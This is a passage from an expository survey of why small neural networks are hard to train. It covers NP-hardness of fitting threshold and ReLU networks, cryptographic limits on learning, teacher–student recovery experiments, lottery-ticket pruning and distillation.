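- The local minimum has minimum norm, meaning that no other weights with the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares.

Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the minimum-norm condition if the starting weights satisfy it. Without that condition, a weaker result holds. From any weights that do not yet compute the target, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing. Furman and colleagues give examples in which relaxing the conditions brings back bad local minima.

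They suggest that the difficulty comes from saddle points instead. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but some direction still leads down. For parity they examine the point where every number in every node is ½. Close to it, moving the weights by a distance $r$ lowers the loss by at most

$$C\, r^{\,n/2 + 1}$$

for some constant $C$. With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so a move of length 0.1, if the bound reaches that far, gains at most $C \times 10^{-17}$. A way down exists, but the gradient near the saddle is far too small to follow in practice.

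This property has been proved for one saddle point. The proof doesn't show that training from a random start comes near that point, or that such saddles cause the whole delay. It is consistent with the results of Barzilai and Shamir, whose lower bounds also depend on the loss being too flat rather than on local minima. Ordinary ReLU networks can have both problems, a loss that is too flat and local minima.

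## Fitting data with three units: the cost of finding the smallest network

Gradient descent fails on large parities, but Gaussian elimination solves them, so other methods can succeed where gradient descent fails. However, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest gave strong evidence that no efficient training method finds a small network whenever one exists. Their network has $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. They ask whether any choice of weights and biases makes the network classify every example in a given training set correctly.

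### Two planes and an NP-complete question

Each hidden unit divides the input space with a plane, so two of them divide it into up to four quadrants. The output unit receives only the two hidden units' outputs, and like any single threshold unit, it cannot compute their XOR. The network can therefore fit the examples only if a single plane separates the classes, or if two planes mark off a quadrant that contains all the examples of one class and none of the other.

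A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which again means in time that grows only as a power of the input's length (polynomial time). Here the proof is a list of weights, and checking it means running the examples through the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, including the travelling salesman problem when phrased as "is there a round trip shorter than this?" A fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

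Fitting a single threshold unit is easy. Each example gives one linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming can solve these inequalities in polynomial time.

### A small instance of the proof

Blum and Rivest show that fitting the three-unit network is NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into it. In set splitting, we are given some items and a list of groups, and must divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely in one part. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting item 2 in one part and items 1 and 3 in the other solves the problem.

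The translation uses one input per item. The origin is a positive example. Each item becomes a negative example, with a 1 in that item's input and 0 elsewhere. Each group becomes a positive example, with a 1 in the input of every member and 0 elsewhere.

A solution to the splitting problem gives the weights directly. Each hidden unit corresponds to one part. Its weights are −1 for the items in that part and $n$ (here 3) for the rest, and it outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above −½.

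| Example | Class | $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$ | $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | + | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | + | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | + | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | − | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | − | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | − | 3 | −1 |

Both units are on at every positive example, and at least one is off at every negative example. An output unit that computes their AND therefore fits the data.

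The converse also holds. Suppose two units are both on at exactly the positive examples, and one of them is on when $a \cdot x > \theta$. This unit is on at the origin, so $\theta$ is negative. If it were off at items 1 and 2, then $a_1 \le \theta$ and $a_2 \le \theta$, so $a_1 + a_2 \le 2\theta < \theta$. The unit would then also be off at (1, 1, 0), which is a positive example. So no unit is off at every member of a group, and assigning each item to a unit that is off at that item gives a valid split.

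Adding the group {1, 3} makes a split impossible, because two of the three items must share a part, so no two planes isolate the positive examples. But the network can still fit the data by isolating the negative examples, which are the only ones where $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ lies between ½ and 1½. Blum and Rivest rule out this solution with three extra inputs and six extra examples. In these inputs, the new positive examples are 101 and 011, and the new negative ones are 100, 010, 001 and 111. The origin is a third positive point, and any two of the three have the same midpoint as some two of the negative points. A plane with all the negative points on one side can therefore have at most one of these positive points on the other, so two planes cannot cut off all three.

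The translation is fast, so a fast method for fitting data with three units would also give a fast method for set splitting. The hardness comes from the growing number of inputs, since the number of units stays at three.

### Searching for the smallest network

An algorithm that could find the fewest hidden threshold units needed to fit any given data set would also determine whether two are enough. Finding the smallest network is therefore at least as hard as Blum and Rivest's fitting problem.

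The problem remains hard when the layout is left open. Lin and Vitter (1991), in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, ask whether any network with at most $K$ threshold units, counting the output unit, fits the data. Deciding this is NP-complete even for $K = 2$, where the output unit receives the inputs and the output of one hidden unit. For $K = 1$, it is the easy linear programming problem. But if size means the number of nonzero weights, finding the smallest network that fits is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for a single unit.

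With few inputs, the difficulty can come from the number of units instead. Suppose the first hidden layer has $k$ threshold units and the later layers can be as large as necessary. Such a network can fit the data if and only if, for every pair of a positive and a negative example, at least one of the $k$ planes separates the two. Megiddo proved in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* that deciding whether $k$ lines can do this for points in the plane is NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input. The proof starts from the problem of covering points with as few lines as possible, which was already known to be hard. It replaces each point with a close pair of points with opposite labels, so that a line through the old point now has to pass between the two new ones. Further points ensure that examples from different pairs are separated too.

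Megiddo shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of planes and the number of inputs are both fixed. One can shift a separating plane until a few examples determine its position, so there are only a limited number of candidates to try. With two inputs, a line can divide 1,000 points in general position in about 500,000 ways, which gives about 125 billion pairs to check. With 100 inputs, however, a single plane can divide 1,000 points in more than $10^{139}$ ways.

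Even knowing the boundary exactly doesn't make the smallest architecture obvious. In *Multilayer Neural Networks*, Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy studied how networks of threshold units can exactly reproduce regions with flat sides. Each plane that forms part of the boundary needs its own unit in the first hidden layer. But adding units for planes that are not part of the boundary sometimes makes a second hidden layer unnecessary. In 1996, they wrote that it was still an open problem which regions one hidden layer can produce.

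### Fitting with ReLU units

ReLU networks have the same difficulty. According to *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), deciding whether two ReLUs can fit a data set exactly is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow. The same question is easy for one ReLU.

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, keep the number of inputs at two and let the number of hidden units grow. Four ReLUs can produce what they call a levee, a long ridge with a flat top. Writing $t = x_2 - s x_1$, it is

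$$\max(0, t+2) - \max(0, t+1) - \max(0, t-1) + \max(0, t-2),$$

which equals 1 for $|t| \le 1$ and 0 for $|t| \ge 2$. The slope $s$ sets the direction in which the ridge runs.

They place data points so that each levee can run in only two or three directions, and each direction stands for a choice, such as making a variable true or false. Where two possible levees cross, a data point with label 1 forces exactly one of them to be present. This lets the data encode a logic puzzle in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. A puzzle with $m$ clauses and $v$ variables has a solution if and only if $4(m+v)$ ReLUs can fit the data exactly.

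An algorithm that guaranteed an error within a fixed multiple of the best possible would have to find an exact fit whenever one exists, because any multiple of zero error is zero. No fast algorithm can do this unless P = NP. Ignoring polynomial factors, the best general exact method that Froese and Hertrich cite takes about $2^k n^{dk}$ steps for $n$ examples, $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units. With 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten units, that is about $10^{63}$ steps.

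Adding a second output may take the problem outside NP. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Problems that can be translated into this one in polynomial time form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that fitting is among the hardest problems in this class, but the proof relied on networks with unusual patterns of connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proved the same result for fully connected networks with one hidden ReLU layer, two inputs and two outputs.

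Bertschinger and colleagues also show that some data sets of rational numbers can be fitted exactly only if some weights are irrational, such as ones involving $\sqrt2$. For these data sets, a list of decimal weights can't serve as a short proof that a fit exists. With one output, irrational weights are never required, and the problem is in NP. For non-algebraic activation functions, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that exact fitting might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always give the right answer.

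These results matter less if a small error is acceptable, because rounded weights may then be accurate enough. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that gradient descent often finds good solutions to ∃ℝ-complete problems, though usually without a guarantee.

### Checking and shrinking a finished network

Two papers from October 2026 start from a given network instead of a data set. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep, narrow ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1. The problem is to decide whether any input makes the output meet a given condition, such as being exactly zero. This is NP-complete with four units per layer and takes polynomial time with one. The cases of two and three units are open, although three are enough for NP-completeness if only certain inputs are allowed.

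A single input can carry many yes-or-no choices in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The choices true, false, true become

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} = 0.453125.$$

The layers read the digits one at a time and test them against the conditions of a logic puzzle. A continuous function can tell the digits 1 and 3 apart because there is a gap between them. The problem involves no training, so the result is about verifying networks, not whether they can be learned.

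Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, shows that minimizing network size is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs $d$, even $d = 1$. The task is to find the fewest hidden units with which a network with two hidden layers can approximate a given ReLU network within a given error, averaged in a suitable sense over the whole input space. Lee translates a logic puzzle into a target network that needs no hidden units if the puzzle has no solution and at least $d+2$ if it has one. The jump reflects the same limit as Johnson's theorem on narrow networks. A nonzero function that vanishes far from the origin needs more than $d$ units in one hidden layer and at least one in the other.

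No hidden units are needed exactly when the constant zero function is close enough to the target. The hard part of Lee's problem is therefore deciding from the target's weights whether it is close to zero overall, which is more like checking a property than searching among layouts. Lin and Vitter had found a similar obstacle for threshold networks, where deciding whether two given networks ever differ is NP-complete.

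### How extra units make fitting easier

All the fitting results above concern worst-case data sets and a network of a prescribed size. Fitting becomes trivial with enough units, as Hutter's count for arbitrary labellings showed for threshold units. For ReLUs, Froese and Hertrich note that one hidden unit per example is enough, as long as no input appears with two different labels. One can compute the weights by choosing a random direction, sorting the examples along it, and using one ReLU per example to bend the output towards the next label. Such a network is another lookup table, and there is no reason to expect it to be right on new cases.

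Less drastic enlargements can make fitting easy and still work on new cases. Blum and Rivest give an example with an output unit that computes XOR. Fitting this three-unit network is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. Yet a single threshold unit can fit any data set that the network can fit, if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. The reason is that the XOR of two half-spaces depends only on the sign of

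$$(w \cdot x + b)(v \cdot x + c),$$

which is a weighted sum of the inputs and their products, plus a constant. Linear programming finds suitable weights. With 100 inputs, there are 5,150 inputs and products, so the single unit has about 25 times as many adjustable numbers as the two hidden units. It therefore needs more examples to be reliable on new cases, and its weights need not reveal two planes.

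In another example from Lin and Vitter, the positive region is a union of $s$ rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Fitting a network built for exactly $s$ rectangles is NP-complete. But a greedy method can fit the data by repeatedly adding the rectangle that covers the most remaining positive examples without including a negative one. For $m$ examples, it uses at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum number of rectangles. If ten rectangles can fit 1,000 examples, the greedy method needs at most 79. The resulting network is small enough compared with the data for Lin and Vitter to prove that the method learns in Valiant's sense.

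*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) shows how to convert any ReLU network of fixed size into another of the same depth that can represent at least as much, and for which an algorithm finds the best weights in polynomial time. The algorithm requires each hidden unit to feed only one other unit. One way to meet this requirement is to copy a unit once for each unit it feeds, which turns three hidden layers of ten units, with one output, into 1,110 hidden units. The guarantee is mainly theoretical, because the running time depends on the number of examples raised to a power that grows with the size of the network.

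### Small networks that no efficient method can learn

Because fitting is hard, learning is also hard if the learner must return a network of the prescribed architecture. Suppose new cases are drawn from the training set itself, with all $m$ examples equally likely. Any network with an error below $1/m$ then fits every example, so a fast learner would solve the fitting problem quickly. The argument does not apply to a learner that may return a rule of any form, such as the single unit with products.

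Cryptography gives examples where even this freedom doesn't help. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces one approach to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who based it on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can create training examples by encrypting many random bits, with the encrypted text as the input and the original bit as the label. A learner that predicts new labels better than chance, whatever the form of its rule, can extract information from other people's messages. So if the scheme is secure, no efficient method can learn to decrypt messages from these examples, even if a small network could decrypt them.

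Zhao describes a result of this kind for intersections of half-spaces, which a hidden layer of threshold units followed by an AND can represent. The result holds if certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard. The number of half-spaces has to grow with the number of inputs, so the result doesn't cover a network with only two planes.

For small networks in general, a weaker assumption is enough to show that learning can be hard, namely that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to evaluate, but given its output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews the known argument. If one-way functions exist, so do families of pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute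 but whose values look random to any efficient test. Networks of polynomial size can imitate those circuits, so some of these networks are impossible to learn efficiently. The paper shows that even one threshold unit, applied repeatedly to its own outputs, can be this hard to learn from inputs and final answers alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that intermediate outputs can reveal enough about the target to make learning easy.

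These targets are hard for every efficient method, unlike parity. A randomly chosen key is enough to make them hard, whereas NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that cryptographic assumptions always give this stronger, average-case hardness.

Zhao warns against concluding that practical networks are unlearnable. The result rules out an efficient method that learns every network of this type under every distribution of inputs. Unlike photographs of cats and dogs, encrypted inputs are designed to hide their labels.

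## Recovering a small network known to exist: teacher–student and pruning experiments

The hardness results above rely on worst-case data sets or encrypted inputs. Teacher–student experiments are a less adversarial test. Researchers label many random inputs with the outputs of a small network, the teacher, and then train a second network, the student, on those examples. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, the teacher's weights would give it zero error, so the approximation error is zero. With enough examples, estimation error is negligible too, so a failed run is due to optimization error.

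### Failure rates at the exact size

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teachers of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\; v_i \cdot x),$$

where the $k$ weight vectors $v_i$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. There are no biases, and every output weight is 1. The inputs follow a normal distribution, for which the average squared error has an exact formula. Gradient descent on that formula amounts to training with unlimited data. For each combination of sizes, Safran and Shamir started 1,000 students from random weights and counted how many ended in a local minimum with a nonzero loss.

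| Teacher units | Failures, student of the same size | Failures, one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

In tests with up to 20 student units, they found no such minima when the student had two or more extra units. The rise in the last column suggests that students of larger teachers may need more than two extra units.

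Gradient descent only ever gets close to a minimum, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that one was really there. Suppose that at the final weights $w$ the slope of the loss $F$ is at most $\varepsilon$, its curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, and the curvature changes at a rate of at most $B$. After a move of length $t$ in any direction, the loss is at least

$$F(w) - \varepsilon t + \frac{\lambda t^2}{2} - \frac{B t^3}{6}.$$

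If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this exceeds $F(w)$ everywhere on some small sphere around $w$, so the sphere must enclose a local minimum. In the six-unit case, the sphere's radius was about $10^{-7}$ and the loss at the minimum was at least 0.025, so the minimum isn't global.

In this six-unit minimum, five student units lie close to five of the teacher's units, and each leans slightly towards the teacher's sixth unit. The remaining student unit points about 140° away from that sixth unit. Along the sixth unit's direction, the student's weights add up to $5 \times 0.308 - 0.6015 \approx 0.94$, compared with 1 for the teacher. The student's output therefore has nearly the right average slope in that direction, but no student unit bends where the sixth teacher unit does.

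A student stuck like this still approximates the teacher well. A loss of 0.025 is a mean squared error of 0.05, about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. In the failed runs with 20 units, the error averages about 1% of the variance. The failure rates thus measure how often training misses the exact solution, and finding that solution is a much stricter requirement than learning a usable classifier.

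Later work partly explains why extra units help. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of these minima into saddle points. One way to add a unit is to split an existing one, which can create a direction in which the loss falls. Two ReLU units, each with half the original unit's incoming weights, together compute the same function as the original, but their weights can then change independently.

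### Easy and hard teachers

Safran and Shamir's teachers all had units at right angles. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three arrangements of the teacher's units:

- In *dissimilar* teachers, the units point in directions as different as possible. Half have output weight +1 and half have −1.
- *Standard* teachers have weights from a normal distribution and no biases in the hidden layer, as in many earlier studies.
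- In *similar* teachers, all units point within 22.5° of a common direction and have output weight +1. Their biases are evenly spaced.

The teachers had 2, 4, 8 or 16 ReLU units in one hidden layer, and each student had the same number as its teacher. The training data were 10,000 normally distributed inputs. Training began with gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), then switched to a method that also uses curvature, to get as close as possible to the nearest minimum. A run counted as a success if its loss ended below $10^{-18}$. The losses of successful and failed runs were far apart, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

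Sandbrink and colleagues describe ten teachers per setting and 50 students per teacher, or 500 runs, but they count 1,500 in their appendix. The success rates below are shares of the completed runs in the appendix.

| Setting | Dissimilar | Standard | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 2 inputs | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 units, 2 inputs | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 units, 2 inputs | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 units, 2 inputs | 3% | 10% | 1% |
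| 4 units, 4 inputs | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 units, 8 inputs | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 units, 16 inputs | 73% | 63% | 48% |

Success falls steeply as the teacher gets more units. It rises with the number of inputs up to eight, then dips at 16. Only about a fifth of the runs with 16 units and about two thirds of those with 16 inputs finished within the time limit, so these two rows are less reliable than the others.

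In every setting except the 16-unit row, dissimilar teachers were the easiest to recover and similar ones the hardest. The pattern was much the same with two smooth activation functions, tanh and softplus (a rounded version of the ReLU). With softplus, none of the 1,500 students recovered a similar teacher with eight units and two inputs.

One might have expected the opposite, since a student could learn the common direction of similar units first and separate them later. However, randomly started student units tend to point in different directions, which gives them a better match to a dissimilar teacher. Take two teacher units in the plane at an angle $\theta$ to each other and two student units in random directions. Pair them so that the sum of the cosines between partners is as large as possible. Sandbrink and colleagues show that this sum is on average

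$$C\,|\sin(\theta/2)|$$

for some constant $C$. It is zero when the teacher's units coincide and largest when they point in opposite directions. In the experiments, too, students that started with a better match were more likely to recover their teacher.

### Where failed runs end up

A ReLU unit bends the network's output where its weighted sum is zero. In many failed runs, training pushed this bend beyond the last data point. The unit is then either off for every example, so it gets no gradient, or on for every example, so it contributes only a straight line.

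The sign of the output weight explains much of this. With one input, a unit bends the output upwards if its output weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. If the target bends upwards, the fit is best without a downward bend, so training moves that bend outside the range of the data. In tests with one teacher unit and one student unit, every student whose output weight started with the wrong sign failed. When the sign was right, success depended on the starting angle between the two units.

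Other runs end in what Sandbrink and colleagues call interior minima, where every bend lies within the data but the student still doesn't match the teacher. In the two-unit case, both student units can converge to the same teacher unit, leaving the other unmatched.

To see when this happens, Sandbrink and colleagues analysed two units without biases in an idealized setting, with unlimited data and output weights that are always optimal. They found no bad local minima when the teacher's two output weights had the same sign, but when the signs differed, they found some at every angle they tested. But in ordinary training with 10,000 examples, same-sign teachers were slightly harder than opposite-sign ones. Unlimited normally distributed data have no edge for a unit to cross, which would explain why the idealized analysis does not show these failures.

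Results for larger networks were consistent with this. Dissimilar teachers led to more interior minima than the other types but far fewer units outside the data. Sandbrink and colleagues also tested dissimilar teachers with output weights of a single sign and similar teachers with output weights of mixed signs. Both variants were only slightly easier to recover than the original similar teachers, so varied directions and varied signs are both needed for a high success rate.

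These findings suggested letting the output weights correct their signs before the biases move the bends outside the data. Raising the learning rate of the output layer and lowering that of the hidden biases increased success for all three types of teacher, because fewer units ended up outside the data. The opposite change made the results worse, and switching to Adam did not help. Changing only the learning rates therefore recovered some of the small networks that ordinary training missed.

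### Pruning a network and rewinding its weights

Pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network, can often remove more than 90% of them without lowering accuracy. But until 2018, researchers usually found that training the pruned architecture from scratch gave lower accuracy.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting weights made the difference. Their procedure has five steps:

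1. Give a large network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of its weights, choosing the smallest in magnitude.
4. Rewind each surviving weight to its value in the copy.
5. Train the surviving network on its own.

Repeating the cycle and deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time gave the best results. After $n$ rounds, $0.8^n$ of the weights are left, which is 3.5% after 15 rounds.

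For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Frankle and Carbin used a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 266,000 weights in total. With 21% of the weights left, the rewound network reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy on new digits was highest with 13.5% of the weights left, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% left, or about 9,600 weights. They call a small network that trains this well a winning ticket, and they hypothesize that a large network with random weights contains one.

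A control experiment kept the surviving connections but gave them new random weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, these networks took 2.5 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. Their accuracy began to fall below the full network's at about that size, while the winning tickets' accuracy did not until about 3% of the weights remained. Both had the same architecture and training data, so the difference came from the starting weights.

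On MNIST, both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the training data with as little as 5% of the weights, so this difference is mostly not a failure to fit the examples. The good starting weights made training faster and the trained network more accurate on new digits. They would thus lower the estimation error in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition more than the optimization error.

Frankle and Carbin found similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small group of weights at every position in an image. Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the procedure found none in VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights. It did find them, with as little as 1.5% of the weights, when the learning rate rose gradually from zero to 0.1 over the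 first 10,000 steps. For another deep but smaller network, they found no settings that produced winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1.

### Rewinding to a later point

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) confirmed other groups' reports that rewinding to the original weights fails on larger problems. ResNet-20, a 274,000-weight network for CIFAR-10, had 91.7% accuracy before pruning. Pruned to 16.8% of its weights, it reached 88.5% after rewinding and 88.8% with fresh random weights, so the original weights gave no advantage. They also gave no advantage in two networks for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

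Rewinding to a point early in training worked. For ResNet-20, 500 steps (0.8% of training) were enough. VGG-16, also trained on CIFAR-10, needed 1.6%, and the two ImageNet networks needed 3.5% and 5.5%.

Frankle and colleagues connect this to the randomness of SGD. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the examples in a different random order, and measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error rises along that line, the order of the examples has changed which minimum training reaches. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when the error did not rise. In the larger networks, the error stayed flat only if the copies were made after a short period of training. So a small network trained from random weights lacks something essential that the large network gains early in training.

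How much the starting weights matter also depends on how oversized the original network is. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, and even a random selection of its connections can match its accuracy if more than 16.8% remain. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, Frankle and colleagues could match it only by pruning and rewinding. For the much smaller ResNet-20, the limits are 80% and 13.4%. This dependence on size helps reconcile these results with those of Zhuang Liu and colleagues, who had found that pruned networks train well from fresh random weights. They had tested VGG-19 networks that kept at least 20% of the weights, and Frankle and Carbin got the same result in that range.

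### Reusing a winning ticket

Reusing a winning ticket's layout with other starting weights would save a great deal of computation, but the layout doesn't work with them. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) examine why in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. The order of the units within a hidden layer is arbitrary, so unit 3 in one trained network may do the same job as unit 17 in another. Applying the first network's layout to the second then deletes the wrong connections. Adnan and colleagues trained both networks in full, matched their units by their responses to the same inputs, and reordered the layout accordingly.

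Reordering the layout closed part of the gap. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the weights, accuracy on new starting weights was 88.7% with the original layout and 89.4% with the reordered one, compared with 91.2% for the winning ticket with its own weights. The match improves in wider networks, but a significant gap remained on ImageNet. The method also requires training a second large network, so it helps explain winning tickets but doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them.

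Adnan and colleagues also retrained a winning ticket several times. The resulting networks disagreed with each other on only 3.5% of their predictions, compared with 9.3% for networks from separate rounds of training and pruning. The rewound weights seem to lead back to almost the same solution each time, so a winning ticket retains a lot of information from the earlier training of the large network.

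It is less clear what makes some starting weights good. Frankle and Carbin tested whether a winning ticket's weights simply started close to their final values, and found that they moved further during training than the other weights did. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied small networks on logical tasks, whose units' features they could identify. In these networks, the winning tickets started near the final features, and the features interfered little with one another. This resembles Sandbrink and colleagues' finding that students do better when their units start near the teacher's, although both results come from small artificial problems.

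A random network can even contain a good classifier before any of its weights have changed. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews work on these "strong" lottery tickets. In one experiment, a large untrained network matched a smaller trained one on ImageNet after some of its connections were deleted. Theorists have proved that, for any given target network, a sufficiently large random network contains a part that approximates it. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result only establishes existence, so one still has to search for the right connections.

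### Learning from a large network's outputs

A large network can also help a small one by providing better labels. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks to recognize the basic sounds of speech in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer to reproduce the averaged outputs of nine deep convolutional networks, which together had an error rate of 18.5%. This technique is now known as distillation.

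| Network | Weights | Error with original labels | Error with the deep networks' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | 12 million | 21.9% | – |
| One deep convolutional network | 13 million | 19.5% | – |

With the original labels, the shallow networks did worse than the deep ones, and increasing their size from 8,000 to 400,000 units did not help. With the deep networks' outputs as labels, the 8,000-unit network slightly outperformed the three-layer network with a similar number of weights. The recordings were the same, so the improvement came from the labels. A shallow network of that size could therefore represent a better classifier than training on the original labels had found.

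The deep networks' outputs contain more information than the original labels. Each original label names one of 183 classes, whereas the new label gives a score for all 183, which shows which sounds are easily confused. Ba and Caruana add that the deep networks may correct mistakes in the original labels. They also observed that shallow networks trained on the original labels began to overfit, or fit peculiarities of the training examples, before they had learned an accurate function. Better labels may therefore reduce estimation error as well as optimization error.

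On CIFAR-10, training a shallow network on the outputs of four deep networks instead of the original labels also reduced its error, from 21.8% to 14.2%. The deep networks' combined error was 11.0%. Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled photographs for the deep networks to label. They also had to give the shallow network a convolutional layer, because networks without one did badly regardless of depth. The shallow network had about 70 million weights, far more than the deep ones, so the experiment shows that depth was less essential than it seemed, but not that a small network was enough.

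### Pruning in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now combine pruning with distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models all derived from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1. The developers prune the large model, train the result to imitate it, and repeat the process for each smaller size. They report that this takes much less computation than training each small model from scratch. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two rounds of the same process, with a half-size model as an intermediate teacher.

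Unlike Frankle and Carbin's method, these methods keep the trained values of the surviving weights, so nobody has to find good starting weights for the small model. Mi:dm's developers also shrink whole layers instead of deleting scattered weights, as Frankle and Carbin do. Adnan and colleagues note that most current hardware cannot take advantage of scattered deletions, so a network with 5% of its weights left may run no faster than the full one.

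Some abilities decline sharply after heavy pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public language model whose developers had removed half of the original's layers and then distilled it on about 94 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The pruned model solved 23.9% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test and 15.3% of the tasks in a standard programming test, or 49% and 34% of the original model's scores. The paper cautions that this case differs in several respects from its own controlled experiments. The result also doesn't show whether a model of that size is incapable of these tasks or whether distillation failed to find the right weights.

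### Why extra units help

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-started small network inside the large one. A larger network would then be easier to train because it contains more candidates. They did not test this, but the XOR experiments of Świrszcz and colleagues allow a rough check. Two ReLU units solved XOR in 23% of runs, and a network with $m$ units contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. If each pair had an independent 23% chance, the success rate would be

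$$1 - 0.77^{\,m(m-1)/2},$$

which is 54% for three units, 79% for four and 98% for six. The measured rates were 47%, 70% and 89%. They are somewhat lower, as one would expect if pairs that share a unit tend to fail together. The conjecture therefore fits XOR fairly well, though the figures don't rule out other explanations.

The proofs about saddle points show that extra units also change the shape of the loss. Sandbrink and colleagues cite a related result by Berfin Şimşek and others, who counted the sets of critical points (points where the gradient is zero) that arise because units are interchangeable. Once the student has about 1.5 times as many units as the teacher, the sets of perfect solutions outnumber the other sets of critical points.

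The number of units that training needs therefore depends on more than the decision boundary. Changing the learning rate, the starting weights or the labels improved results without adding units. When none of these changes is possible, training a large network and pruning it is a practical way to get a small one, but it still requires training the large network. Frankle and Carbin's procedure can require training a network 15 or more times.

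Adding units does not guarantee recovery either. Sandbrink and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which students twice as wide as their teachers rarely recovered the hardest teachers, and extra units did not make training succeed on large parities. More units provide more starting points, but these help little if hardly any of them gives gradient descent a signal to follow.

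## Random labellings: what the no free lunch theorems prove

The failures described so far each involve a particular training method or family of targets, but the no free lunch theorems apply to all learning methods. They prove that no method predicts unseen cases better than any other when results are averaged evenly over every possible target. By themselves, the theorems don't explain why a network that exists can be hard to find, or why each problem needs its own architecture, though people often cite them for this alongside the universal approximation theorem. This is because small networks can't represent most of the targets in that average.

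### Eight inputs, five of them seen

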